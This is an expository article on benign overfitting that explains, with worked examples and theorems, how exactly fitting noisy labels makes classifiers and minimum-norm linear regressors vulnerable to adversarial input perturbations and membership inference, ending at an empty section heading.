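# What fitting noisy training data exactly costs in adversarial robustness and privacy

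## Fitting noisy data exactly, and the two kinds of sensitivity it creates

In supervised learning, an algorithm builds a prediction rule from examples already labeled with answers, such as photographs labeled with the objects in them or blood tests labeled with diagnoses. In almost any large collection, some labels are wrong. A predictor that reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones, interpolates its data, and large neural networks often end their training in or near that state. Statisticians long considered this a mistake, but work since about 2018 has shown, for a growing list of methods, that it need not reduce accuracy on new data. However, accuracy on ordinary new inputs does not measure how easily a small change to an input changes the prediction, or how much the predictor reveals about its training examples.

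### Noisy labels and exact fits

The training data are n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each input xᵢ is a list of d numbers. The pairs are independent, and their inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the predictor will be used on later. In classification, the label is a class, here one of two. Label noise means that a training label differs from the input's true class with probability η, the label noise rate. In regression, the label is a real number, yᵢ = f⋆(xᵢ) + ξᵢ, where f⋆ is the function to learn and the error ξᵢ has mean zero and variance σ². The error on a new example is unpredictable, so no predictor's average squared error on new labels can fall below σ², the noise floor. Similarly, in classification, a predictor that always gives the true class will not match a fraction η of new noisy labels.

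A predictor f interpolates when f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training example i, so its training error is zero. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) also covers a looser version, in which f matches every label to within a fixed tolerance. This probably better describes a network after a finite amount of training.

A model is overparameterized when it has more adjustable parameters (p) than training examples (n). Infinitely many coefficient vectors typically fit the data exactly in such a linear model, and the training method determines which one is found. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) restates the known result that gradient descent started from zero converges to the shortest of these vectors, the minimum-norm interpolator. A training method's preference for some exact fits over others is called its inductive bias.

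Standard risk is the expected error on new, unaltered inputs. In classification, some papers count errors against the true class and others against a fresh noisy label. A predictor that is wrong about the true class at rate e disagrees with noisy labels at rate η + e(1 − 2η), so the two error rates can be quite different.

### The running example

The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the closest training input. Suppose η = 0.1 and noise flips each label independently of where its input lies. Suppose also that the true class is locally constant, meaning that almost every input has a small ball around it in which the class does not change. This is plausible for photographs, since a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat.

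The rule interpolates because the closest training input to xᵢ is xᵢ itself, at distance zero, so the prediction at xᵢ is yᵢ (provided no two training inputs coincide). With n = 10,000, the rule reproduces about 1,000 wrong labels.

When n is large, the training input nearest to a new input x lies inside the ball where the class is constant, so it has the same true class as x. The prediction is right unless noise flipped that neighbour's label, which happens with probability 0.1, so the rule errs on about 10% of new inputs, measured against their true class. More data does not lower this rate. Each training point determines the prediction for the region of inputs closer to it than to any other training point. A sample ten times larger makes these regions smaller, but about a tenth of them still have the wrong label.

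The error rate on fresh noisy labels is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18, or 2η(1 − η), while the best possible is 0.10. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) restates this classical limit for the rule before constructing better interpolators.

One way to reduce the errors is to let the five nearest neighbours vote. The vote is wrong only if noise has flipped at least three of the five labels, which has a probability of about 0.9%. But the voting rule no longer interpolates, because a mislabelled training point's neighbours usually outvote it at its own location.

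### How an exact fit can still be accurate

The old suspicion of interpolation was reasonable, because a model flexible enough to fit any set of labels would also fit random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it has found a real pattern. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) quote a textbook's claim that interpolating fits are "unlikely to predict future data well at all". The standard example is a polynomial with as many coefficients as data points, which passes through every point but swings wildly between them.

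Theory supported the same view. *Deep learning* (2021) explains that classical guarantees bound the gap between the error on new data and the error on the training data, and that the classical approach is to keep this gap small. An interpolator of noisy labels has zero training error, but its error on new labels is at least the noise floor, so the gap cannot be small even for the best possible interpolator. A theory built on small gaps was therefore of little use here.

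In 2017, however, Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks to fit every label in data with substantial label noise, and the networks still predicted reasonably well. Bartlett and colleagues named this phenomenon benign overfitting: a model interpolates noisy data, but its error on new data approaches the best possible as the sample grows.

A modified five-neighbour vote shows that a rule can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict new inputs accurately. The modified rule returns the stored label for any input that exactly matches a training input and takes the vote everywhere else, so it fits all 10,000 labels. A new input almost never matches a training input exactly, so the error on new inputs stays at 0.9%. Letting the number of voters grow slowly with the training set would drive that error to zero. Nikolaou (2026) analyses a similar rule in *What Interpolators Store and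 What They Express*.

That rule is contrived, but more natural methods work on the same principle. Belkin and colleagues average the labels of nearby training points, giving each point a weight that grows without bound as the new input approaches it. At a training input, that point's own label outweighs all the others, so the fit is exact. A short distance away, the prediction again averages the nearby labels. They prove that in regression the error of this fit shrinks at the best rate any method can guarantee under standard smoothness conditions. The fit departs from the good function only in narrow spikes around the training points, where new inputs rarely fall.

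Linear predictors cannot form spikes, but Bartlett and colleagues found that the minimum-norm interpolator can fit the noise along directions in which inputs vary little. Suppose the inputs vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along far more than n others, the weak directions. Each training input then has its own pattern of small values along the weak directions, almost unrelated to any other input's. Adjusting the coefficients along those directions can shift the prediction at xᵢ by exactly ξᵢ while barely changing the prediction at a new input, whose pattern is different. They show that the noise does little harm to accuracy if and only if there are enough weak directions, in a precise sense, compared with n. When p = n and all directions vary equally, this condition fails, and the excess error stays above a constant multiple of σ².

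Both mechanisms depend on new inputs not repeating the training inputs. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) states that benign overfitting requires the test distribution to have vanishing overlap with the training data, because an interpolator's expected loss on the training points is at least the noise level. The errors are concentrated where they have almost no weight in an average over new inputs.

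*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by their error as n grows. Benign methods approach the best possible error, catastrophic ones do no better than guessing (in regression their error grows without limit), and tempered ones settle in between. The nearest-neighbour rule is tempered, and the deep networks trained to interpolation in the paper's experiments were too. When a large image network learned to tell animals from vehicles, its test error stayed above zero however much data it had. Across the paper's classification tasks, the limiting error against clean labels rose roughly one for one with the rate of flipped training labels. The nearest-neighbour example behaves the same way, so it is a less artificial stand-in for a trained network than it looks.

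Input dimension also affects whether overfitting is tempered or benign. For two-layer networks on a simple distribution, *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that overfitting gradually changes from tempered to benign as the dimension d increases. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* adds that the type of overfitting can also depend on the shape of the input distribution and on which norm the interpolator minimizes.

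Nikolaou describes the difference between good and poor interpolators in terms of storage and expression. Storage is the information a trained model retains about its training labels, and he proves that every interpolator stores the same amount of label noise. Expression is how much the prediction at a new input depends on which training set the algorithm received. In his test task, with 4,096 training points and labels flipped at a rate of 10% or 20% depending on the input, five learners fitted essentially every label. Their error above the best achievable ranged from 0.001 for a rule that memorizes and votes to 0.131 for a full-depth decision tree, with a random forest at 0.005 and one nearest neighbour at 0.125.

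### Interpolating, overparameterized, overfitted

"Interpolating", "overparameterized" and "overfitted" are often used interchangeably, which causes a fair number of disputes about exact fitting. An interpolating predictor fits its training set exactly. An overparameterized model has more parameters, p, than training examples, n, which can be checked before training begins. An overfitted predictor, in the ordinary sense, has absorbed noise and predicts new data worse than a looser fit would. In practice, a predictor can have some of these properties without the others.

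| Predictor | Fits every label | p > n | Worse on new data than a looser fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nearest neighbour, 10% of labels flipped | yes | has no adjustable parameters | yes |
| Minimum-norm linear fit with a great many weak directions | yes | yes | barely |
| Linear fit with p > n and a well-chosen ridge penalty | no | yes | no |
| Straight line through many noiseless points on a line | yes | no | no |
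| Large network trained past its best moment, short of an exact fit | no | yes | yes |

The ridge penalty in the third row discourages large coefficients, and *Fit without fear* (2021) describes it as the classical prescription for a predictor that does not interpolate. The last row matches what Mallinar and colleagues observed when they trained a network to learn a constant function from noisy values. Its test error reached nearly the best possible level early on, then began to climb once the training error had dropped below the noise floor, before the network had finished fitting the labels. The phrase "benign overfitting" adds to the confusion because "overfitting" there means only that the model has interpolated noise, whether or not this is harmful.

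*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) shows that the minimum-norm linear fit can become arbitrarily easy to attack in the same regime where its standard risk vanishes. Hao and Zhang also point out that with noiseless labels, the same overparameterized, interpolating fit is a projection of the true coefficient vector and stays robust. The fragility in this setting therefore comes from fitting noise, not from overparameterization alone or from fitting clean data exactly.

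### A change in the input and a change in the training set

Robustness is about how a trained predictor's output changes when we move its input slightly. Privacy is about how the output for a fixed input changes when we change one training example and retrain.

Adversarial risk measures robustness as the expected error when an adversary may first move each new input by up to r in the worst direction. For classification, *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) counts an input as an error if the model assigns any point within distance r of it a class other than the input's true class. With r = 0 this is the standard risk, and it never falls as r grows. The adversary here is someone who controls the inputs to a deployed model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this evasion in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and one of its examples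 is a stop sign altered so that a vision system mistakes it for a speed limit sign.

Membership inference means deciding, from a model's behaviour, whether a given example was in its training set. The attacker alters nothing. He already has a candidate record and usually needs only to query the model and look at its answers. Revealing membership can be damaging on its own. If a hospital trained a model on the records of its HIV patients, confirming that a person's record was among them discloses the diagnosis. NIST names medical records as a case where leaks from models matter most.

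The two kinds of sensitivity have a common mathematical form. In *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019) treat privacy and robustness as the same requirement, that a randomized procedure send neighbouring points to nearly the same distribution of outputs. For differential privacy, the standard formal privacy guarantee, the points are databases, neighbours differ in one row, and the procedure is the training algorithm. For robustness, the points are single inputs, neighbours lie within distance r of each other, and the procedure is the trained classifier.

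Robustness and privacy have a similar form, but neither implies the other. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same jagged function is perfectly private but very easy to attack. If an algorithm instead returns a model that always predicts the label of the first training example, changing the input never changes the prediction, but the model reveals that person's label to everyone.

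Fitting label noise exactly creates both kinds of sensitivity. In the running example, the classifier predicts the wrong class in the region around a mislabelled training point xᵢ, and the right class in most of the surrounding regions. An adversary who can push a nearby input into the region around xᵢ causes an error, and how far he typically has to push it depends on geometry and sample size. If the example is deleted from the training set, the prediction at xᵢ comes from the next-nearest neighbour, whose label is most likely correct. The wrong prediction is therefore a sign that the example was in the training set, and memorization scores measure this effect.

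The amended five-neighbour rule errs on fewer than one new input in a hundred, but it is no safer in either respect. It still returns the wrong class at about 1,000 exact locations. An adversary can cause an error if just one of them lies within distance r of the input, and anyone who already holds one of those records can breach privacy by querying the rule with it.

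## Mislabelled training points and nearby inputs in classification

An interpolating classifier fits every training label, so if noise has flipped the label of a training input xᵢ, the classifier gives the wrong class at xᵢ. Suppose the classifier is right about a new input x that has the same true class as xᵢ and lies within distance r of xᵢ. An adversary who can move inputs by up to r can shift x onto xᵢ and cause an error, so x adds to the adversarial risk.

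The argument uses the classifier's output only at a single training point, where interpolation fixes it, so the argument applies equally to a neural network, a nearest-neighbour rule or a lookup table. The remaining step is to find how often a new input has a mislabelled training point of the same true class close enough for an adversary to move the input to it.

If 20 training points of x's class lie within r of x in the running example, where η = 0.1, the chance that all 20 kept their correct labels is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The adversary therefore has at least one mislabelled point within reach with a probability of about 88%. That probability is 41% with five points within r and 99% with 44. With cleaner labels, at η = 0.01, it still reaches 88%, but this takes about 210 points. The amended five-neighbour rule is exposed to exactly the same extent.

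More generally, let μ(B) be the probability that a random input falls within r of x and shares its class. The chance that none of the n training examples falls there with a flipped label is (1 − ημ(B))ⁿ, or roughly exp(−ηnμ(B)). So this attack is likely to fail at x only while nμ(B), the expected number of training points within r of x that share its class, stays below about 1/η. This expected number can be large where inputs are densely packed and close to zero where they are sparse in a high-dimensional space.

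### Errors close to every input

The basic observation comes from Belkin and colleagues (2018), who considered an interpolating classifier whose error approaches the best possible as the training set grows. They assumed that inputs have positive density throughout a bounded region and that labels everywhere in it have some chance of being wrong. The probability of drawing an input on which this classifier disagrees with the best possible one then approaches zero. But for any distance, however small, a large enough training set will almost certainly leave every point in the region within that distance of such an input.

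Their proof covers the region with finitely many small balls and takes n large enough for each ball to contain a mislabelled training point. It gives no figure for n. The result is consistent with the common experience that random perturbations seldom fool a network but a targeted search easily does. Belkin and colleagues conjectured that this vulnerability might be a general weakness of interpolating methods, since some non-interpolating local rules can resist certain attacks.

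However, those local rules need a lot of averaging. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) show in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* that when a fixed number of neighbours vote, the distance from an input to the nearest point that receives a different class shrinks to zero as n grows, wherever the labels are noisy. This includes the plain five-neighbour vote, which does not interpolate. In a large sample, noise will have flipped three of the five nearest labels at some spot close to any given input. Exact fitting is therefore sufficient but not necessary for this kind of fragility in the limit.

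Wang and colleagues also proved that the vote becomes as robust as the best possible classifier if the number of voters grows at least as fast as √(dn log n). For n = 10,000 training points and d = 784 input dimensions, this expression is about 8,500, which is most of the training set. They say this is too many voters for practical use and leave open whether that many are necessary.

### A theorem with a sample size

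Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, put a number on "enough data". Suppose there are M balls of radius r/2 that together contain at least a fraction c₁ of the inputs. Suppose each ball contains at least c₂/M of the inputs, where 0 < c₂ ≤ c₁, and the true class is constant within each ball. If

n ≥ (M/(ηc₂)) log(M/q),

then with probability at least 1 − q, every classifier that interpolates the training data has adversarial risk at least c₁.

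In the proof, a random training example lands in a given ball and has its label flipped with probability at least ηc₂/M. The chance that this happens to none of the n examples is at most exp(−ηc₂n/M), which is at most q/M by the condition on n. By a union bound over the M balls, the chance that some ball lacks a mislabelled example is at most q. Otherwise, an adversary can move every input in every ball onto a mislabelled example of the same true class, because two points in a ball of radius r/2 are at most r apart.

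For instance, suppose the data form 100 equally common, well-separated clusters, each belonging to one class and fitting in a ball of radius r/2. With η = 0.1 and q = 0.05, the theorem applies once there are about 7,600 training examples. Each cluster then holds about 76 of them, roughly seven or eight mislabelled, and every new input is open to attack.

Sanyal and colleagues also describe a task in which a classifier can be perfectly robust if it does not fit every training label. The inputs fall in short intervals around a few whole numbers, and the true class is constant on each interval. A classifier that rounds each input to the nearest whole number can learn the right class for each interval by majority vote. It then makes no errors on new inputs, even when an adversary moves them by less than 1/4, but it does not fit the flipped training labels. A classifier made of many small intervals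 can fit those labels too and still make no errors on unaltered inputs. However small r is, with enough data every classifier of this kind that fits all the training labels has an adversarial risk of at least 0.1.

As Paleka and Sanyal point out, the theorem rests on two strong assumptions. Each ball must be dense, meaning it holds a fair share of the inputs, and must contain only one class. Well-separated clusters meet both conditions, but real data may not. Paleka and Sanyal doubt that the conditions hold even for MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, or for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They also report some evidence against the single-class assumption.

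### The theorem without those assumptions

Paleka and Sanyal's own theorem starts from any closed and bounded region C that has a positive probability μ(C) of containing a new input. The covering number N is the smallest number of balls of radius r/2 whose union contains C. It measures how much room C takes up on the scale of the attack. If

n ≥ (8N/(μ(C)η)) log(2N/q),

then with probability at least 1 − q, every interpolating classifier has adversarial risk at least μ(C)/4. The probability refers only to the draw of the training data. Once flipped labels are spread through C, any classifier that fits them is vulnerable, including one that someone designs afterwards with full knowledge of the true classes. If all inputs lie in a bounded region, C can be that whole region, and the guaranteed risk is 1/4.

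The proof replaces the two assumptions with a way of choosing suitable inputs and balls.

1. One of the two true classes accounts for at least half of the probability in C. Call the inputs of that class C₀ and ignore the others. This halves the guaranteed risk, but the balls may now contain both classes, because the argument only ever compares two points of C₀.
2. At least nμ(C)/4 of the training inputs fall in C₀, except with probability q/2. The expected number is at least twice that, and a standard concentration bound controls the shortfall.
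3. The N balls that cover C also cover C₀. Discard every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of the probability in C₀. There are at most N such balls, so they hold less than half of it between them. The remaining balls are dense and contain at least half of C₀, which costs another factor of two.
4. A training input from C₀ lands in a given dense ball and has a flipped label with probability at least η/(2N). Among nμ(C)/4 such inputs, the chance that none does so is at most exp(−ηnμ(C)/(8N)), which the condition on n makes no larger than q/(2N). Over all the dense balls, the chance of a miss is at most q/2.
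5. Every input of C₀ in a dense ball is therefore within r of a mislabelled input of the same true class. These inputs have a probability of at least ½ × ½ × μ(C), which is μ(C)/4.

The logarithm appears because every dense ball must contain a mislabelled example. Most balls get one early, but the last few take longer, like the last few cards in a collector's set.

The new theorem is more general, but it gives a weaker result for the 100 clusters above. With N = 100 and μ(C) = 1, it applies from about 66,000 examples and guarantees a risk of 1/4, while the original applies from 7,600 and guarantees a risk of 1. Paleka and Sanyal describe their guarantee as slightly stronger than the original because c₁ replaces the smaller c₂ in the sample size. This is true when some of the balls are much lighter than others, but the original theorem is stronger when the balls are equally heavy.

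Some of the inputs in C may be vulnerable even without label noise. Near a true border between classes, an adversary can push an input across even if the classifier is perfect, and the definition of adversarial risk counts this as an error. Noise would then add less than μ(C)/4 to the risk. Paleka and Sanyal therefore leave such regions out of C, apply the theorem to the rest, and add the risk near the border separately.

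### The sample size in high dimension

The condition on n is easy to satisfy in a few dimensions but infeasible in many. Suppose the inputs fill the unit cube and the adversary may change each coordinate by up to r = 0.2, a per-coordinate limit of the kind usually used for attacks on images. The balls of radius r/2 are cubes of side 0.2, and 5ᵈ of them fill the unit cube. With η = 0.1 and q = 0.05, the theorem requires the following numbers of examples.

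| Input dimension d | Covering number N | Training examples required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | about 2,100 |
| 2 | 25 | about 14,000 |
| 5 | 3,125 | about 3 million |
| 10 | about 10 million | about 15 billion |
| 784 (MNIST) | about 10⁵⁴⁸ | about 10⁵⁵³ |

Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate 10⁷⁸⁴ for MNIST. The difference hardly matters, because label noise already harms the networks they discuss with 50,000 training images, and the theorem cannot explain why.

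In low dimensions, fitting noisy labels exactly makes a classifier less robust, and a classifier that does not interpolate can avoid this harm. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, derived the best rates that any classifier can guarantee under attack when the probability of each label varies smoothly with the input. In one of their one-dimensional examples, the attack radius shrinks as 1/√n, and the best adversarial risk exceeds the ordinary noise level by an amount that shrinks as n^(−3/8). With n = 10,000, the radius is 0.01, and if the training points are evenly spread, about 200 of them lie within that distance of a typical input. Wherever a tenth of the labels are wrong, an exact fit will almost certainly predict both classes among those 200 points, so the adversary can cause an error whatever the correct answer is. The problem worsens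 with more data, because the number of points within reach grows as √n. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by fitting a smooth curve to many labels at a time, with more smoothing for stronger attacks.

The theorem might still apply usefully to images if they do not fill the cube but lie on a flat surface of k dimensions, because a covering number for Euclidean distance then depends on k and not on d. Paleka and Sanyal tested this idea with a calculation. If N grows as (1/r)ᵏ, a larger radius lets the same sample produce the same adversarial risk with less noise, and k can be calculated from how much less. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an adversarial error of 80% both at a noise rate of 0.7 with r = 0.001 and at a noise rate of 0.1 with r = 0.004. The radius rises fourfold while the noise falls sevenfold, so 4ᵏ ≈ 7 and k is about 1.4. That is implausibly low for photographs, so the theorem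 probably doesn't describe the main cause of errors in these networks, even after allowing for structure in the data.

A bound on steepness has the same limitation. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves that any function that interpolates n noisy examples in d dimensions has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of n^(1/d). The Lipschitz constant is the steepest rate at which a function's output changes with its input. For 50,000 examples in 784 dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 1.01, so the bound barely constrains the function. The bound grows substantially only when n is exponentially large in d.

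#### Data that crowd together

The required sample can be small if many inputs lie in a small part of the space, because C need not contain all the data. In an example from Paleka and Sanyal, a fraction w of the inputs is spread evenly over a small cube of side r, and the rest over the unit cube. Taking C to be the unit cube gives the enormous numbers above. If C is instead the small cube, one ball of radius r/2 covers it, so N = 1 in any dimension. With w = 0.2, η = 0.1 and q = 0.05, about 1,500 examples are then enough to guarantee an adversarial risk of at least 0.05.

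A direct count gives an even stronger result when the small cube contains a single class. One flipped label anywhere in the cube makes every point in it vulnerable, so the risk is at least 0.2, and 150 examples are enough to produce such a label with 95% probability. The theorem's constants are therefore far from the best possible in easy cases like this one.

The theorem is best applied to the region C that minimizes N log N/μ(C) among those with enough probability for the risk one wants to prove. Paleka and Sanyal note that it isn't known whether this region can be found efficiently. For a real dataset, the covering numbers of the best regions are therefore unknown, and the figure for the full cube is only an upper limit on what the theorem requires.

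#### A robust exact fit on the sphere

Paleka and Sanyal show that no proof can bring the requirement down to realistic sample sizes for all data. In their counterexample, the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, the true class is 1 when the first coordinate exceeds 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and r is less than 1/4 in Euclidean distance. The training set has 1.01ᵈ examples, with any label noise rate below 1. A classifier that returns the stored label at each training input and the true class everywhere else interpolates this data, but its adversarial risk goes to zero as d grows.

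An input can be vulnerable under this classifier only if it is near a training point or the border between the classes. Two random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are almost at right angles, so they are about 1.41 apart. The chance that a given training point lies within 1/4 of a new input is less than exp(−d/40). There are at most exp(d/80) training points, so the chance that any of them is that close is less than exp(−d/80). Inputs near the border are also exponentially rare, because their first coordinate is at least 1/4, while the coordinates of a random point on the sphere are typically around 1/√d.

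For d = 3,072, the dimension of CIFAR-10 images, 1.01ᵈ is about 20 trillion. A classifier can therefore fit 20 trillion noisy labels exactly and remain robust on almost every input, if the inputs are spread this evenly. The classes are rather artificial, since class 1 is extremely rare in high dimension, but the distance between training points does not depend on how the classes divide the sphere.

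Paleka and Sanyal call their theorem tight because of this example. It is tight in the sense that no sample size polynomial in d is enough for all distributions. However, 1.01ᵈ is still far below the covering number of the sphere, which is roughly 10ᵈ for r = 0.2.

### Random flips and chosen flips

The theorems assume that noise strikes labels at random. An adversary who could choose which labels to corrupt would do more damage with the same number of flips, by placing them where they expose the most inputs. Paleka and Sanyal proved that the advantage is limited. They compared a poisoner, who adds ηn mislabelled points of his choice to a training set of n, with random noise that flips each label in a larger training set with probability η. They counted only the inputs within reach of a mislabelled point and left aside those near a class border. If R is the share of inputs that the poisoner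 exposes at radius r, random noise exposes at least R/2 at radius 2r, provided that the larger training set has at least

(2n/R)(log(ηn) + log(1/q))

examples.

The proof is similar to the one above. We draw a ball of radius r around each of the poisoner's points, so that together the balls contain all the inputs he exposes. We then discard the balls that hold less than R/(2ηn) of the inputs, which loses at most half of the total. Each remaining ball is dense enough for a random sample of the stated size to put a mislabelled example in it. That example will usually not be at the centre, where the poisoner put his, but it is within 2r of everything else in the ball, so the radius doubles. The logarithm again comes from needing a mislabelled example in every ball.

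Both concessions are larger in practice than they sound. With n = 10,000, η = 0.1, R = 0.5 and q = 0.05, the formula gives about 400,000 examples, so random noise flips about 40,000 labels to achieve half the effect that the poisoner achieves with 1,000. Doubling the radius multiplies the volume of a ball by 2ᵈ, an enormous factor for images, although to someone looking at the picture, a change of 0.2 per pixel is not so different from a change of 0.1.

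The result shows that random noise is close to the worst case as n grows, so the theorems may carry over only partly to real errors. Mistakes that fall mainly on rare, isolated inputs make few other inputs vulnerable to attack, and human labelling errors seem to follow this pattern to some extent.

### What the argument leaves to inductive bias

Random label noise therefore gives every interpolating classifier a substantial adversarial risk once the training data are dense on the scale of the attack, regardless of the model or training method. For data spread thinly over many dimensions, the sphere example shows that there is no such guarantee at realistic sample sizes, and the risk depends on how the classifier behaves between the training points.

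When the nearest-neighbour rule is trained on the same 1.01ᵈ points on the sphere, with η = 0.1 and r = 0.2, all the training points are about equally far from a new input x, so a small push is enough to change which of them is nearest. The nearest is the one with the largest inner product with x, which is about 0.14 with this many points. Moving x by 0.17 in the direction of a mislabelled point raises its inner product with that point by 0.17, and with any other training point by no more than about 0.02. If the mislabelled point started with a positive inner product, as about half of them do, it is now the nearest. Its label then decides the prediction, even though the point is still more than a unit away.

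Two classifiers can therefore fit the same noisy labels exactly, one with an adversarial risk near zero and the other with a risk near one. The robust classifier assigns each wrong label only to the mislabelled point, whereas the nearest-neighbour rule also assigns it to the region around that point. The robust classifier in the sphere example was built using the true classes, which no learning algorithm has access to, so the example does not show that ordinary training is safe.

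Some training methods find robust exact fits, at least in simple models. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) studied adversarial training, which uses inputs altered in the worst direction within a fixed radius. They proved that a linear classifier trained this way can overfit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible standard and adversarial risk, if the perturbations are moderate and each class follows a standard kind of distribution. However, Paleka and Sanyal constructed a class of models whose inductive bias makes every exact fit fragile with only about 1/η examples.

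No tighter bound for all interpolating classifiers seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. When Peng and Yang reviewed the subject in January 2026, before proving a counterpart for regression, they cited Belkin and colleagues and Sanyal and colleagues on the robustness of interpolating classifiers. They also cited Donhauser and colleagues (2021) on linear regression and classification, but that work analyses only the minimum-norm interpolator. Given the sphere example, a tighter bound would have to assume something about the data or the model. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer of k neurons, a sample size polynomial in k and d, divided by η, is enough to force a constant adversarial risk for some distribution on the unit cube. Such a result would be informative only if it held for samples not much larger than kd, roughly the number of parameters, because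 a standard network of this kind could not fit many more random flips than that.

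## How noise inflates the minimum-norm linear fit

A linear predictor has little freedom between its training points because it predicts x·w for every input x, using the same coefficient vector w. A coefficient that helps fit the error in one training label therefore also affects the prediction at every other input. For linear regression, a short calculation shows how much this increases the error under adversarial attack.

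Here the function to learn is linear, so yᵢ = xᵢ·w⋆ + ξᵢ, where w⋆ is the true coefficient vector. When d > n and X is the n × d matrix whose rows are the training inputs, the minimum-norm interpolator (the shortest exact fit) is

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The excess standard risk S is the average of (x·ŵ − x·w⋆)² over new inputs x, so it excludes the noise floor. The adversarial risk A is the same average when an adversary can first move the predictor's input by a Euclidean distance of up to r, while the correct answer remains x·w⋆.

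### Coefficient length and adversarial risk

Moving x by δ changes the prediction by δ·ŵ. Of all the moves of length r, a move along ŵ changes it most, by r‖ŵ‖, so ‖ŵ‖ is the predictor's Lipschitz constant. If the error before the attack is e, the adversary chooses the sign that makes it larger, and the squared error becomes

(|e| + r‖ŵ‖)² = e² + 2r‖ŵ‖|e| + r²‖ŵ‖².

The middle term is never negative, and it is at most e² + r²‖ŵ‖² because 2ab ≤ a² + b². Averaging gives the inequality that Hao and Zhang start from:

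S + r²E‖ŵ‖² ≤ A ≤ 2(S + r²E‖ŵ‖²).

The adversarial risk of an accurate predictor is therefore within a factor of about two of r²‖ŵ‖², and that of the true function is exactly r²‖w⋆‖².

An accurate predictor can have a much longer coefficient vector than w⋆. A wrong coefficient adds to S only in proportion to the variance of the inputs along its direction, so large coefficients add little to S where inputs hardly vary. The attack term r²‖ŵ‖² weights every direction equally, because the adversary can push an input even in directions where inputs hardly vary. Every other exact linear fit has a larger attack term, because ŵ is by definition the shortest.

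### The length needed to fit the noise

Suppose the inputs have a few strong directions, which carry the signal, and m weak directions with total variance V. Let zᵢ be the part of xᵢ in the weak directions. If the fit gets the strong coefficients nearly right, the weak coefficients u have to reproduce the errors, so zᵢ·u = ξᵢ for every training example.

Each zᵢ has a squared length of about V. When m is much larger than n, any two of them are almost at right angles. The shortest solution is then approximately

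u ≈ (ξ₁z₁ + … + ξₙzₙ)/V.

The inner product of this vector with zᵢ is about ξᵢV/V = ξᵢ, as required, because the other terms are close to zero. Each example adds ξᵢ²/V to the squared length, so fitting the noise in all n examples adds about nσ²/V. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* derives the same figure from the dual of the minimization problem and extends it to fits that minimize other norms.

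These coefficients cause a much smaller error on a new input. If the weak directions share V equally, each has variance V/m, and the average squared error from u is ‖u‖²V/m, or about nσ²/m. V cancels here, but the attack term still depends on it.

In this equal-variance setting, with few strong directions, overfitting is benign when V ≪ n ≪ m. The condition n ≪ m keeps the fitted noise from affecting new predictions. The condition V ≪ n is needed because the minimum-norm fit uses coefficients on the weak directions to explain part of the signal whenever that shortens the coefficient vector. If a strong direction has variance 1, the fit multiplies its true coefficient by about n/(n + V), which is close to 1 only when V is small compared with n. But a small V/n also makes nσ²/V large, so a fit that recovers the signal is also steep.

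### A worked example

Suppose n = 1,000 and the inputs have one strong direction of variance 1 and 100,000 weak directions of total variance V = 10. The true coefficient vector has length 1 and lies along the strong direction, the noise variance is σ² = 0.1, and the adversary can move inputs by r = 0.5.

Fitting the noise adds 1,000 × 0.1/10 = 10 to the squared norm, bringing it to about 11. The attack term is therefore 0.25 × 11 = 2.75, compared with 0.25 for the true function. The weak coefficients add 1,000 × 0.1/100,000 = 0.001 to the excess standard risk, and errors in the strong coefficient add another 0.0002.

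The adversarial risk is between 2.75 and 5.5 by the inequality above, and about 2.85 for Gaussian inputs. Under attack, this almost perfect predictor is therefore worse than predicting zero for every input, which has an adversarial risk of 1 because the true values have variance 1 and no attack can change a constant prediction.

The worst push of length r changes the prediction by r‖ŵ‖, or about 1.66, while a random push of the same length typically changes it by about 0.005. The worst push is hard to notice in any single coordinate because it moves each weak coordinate by only about 15% of its standard deviation.

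The adversary could reach a training point in the classification argument, but he can't in this example because two random inputs are about 4.7 apart. Instead he adds or subtracts a small fraction of every training input's weak part, typically about 0.5%, to change x. To raise the prediction, he adds it where noise raised the label and subtracts it where noise lowered the label. To lower the prediction, he does the reverse. Each of the 1,000 changes to x moves the prediction only slightly, but they all move it in the same direction.

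More data can make the predictor both more accurate and easier to attack. In the table below, V stays at 10 and the number of weak directions grows as n²/10.

| Training examples n | Weak directions m | Excess standard risk | Attack term r²‖ŵ‖² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.0012 | 2.75 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 0.00011 | about 25 |
| 100,000 | 1 billion | 0.000011 | about 250 |

Increasing V would make the fit more robust to attack but less accurate. With V = 1,000, the noise would add only 0.1 to the squared norm, but the fitted coefficient would be half the true one, and the excess standard risk would be about 0.25.

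### The general theorem

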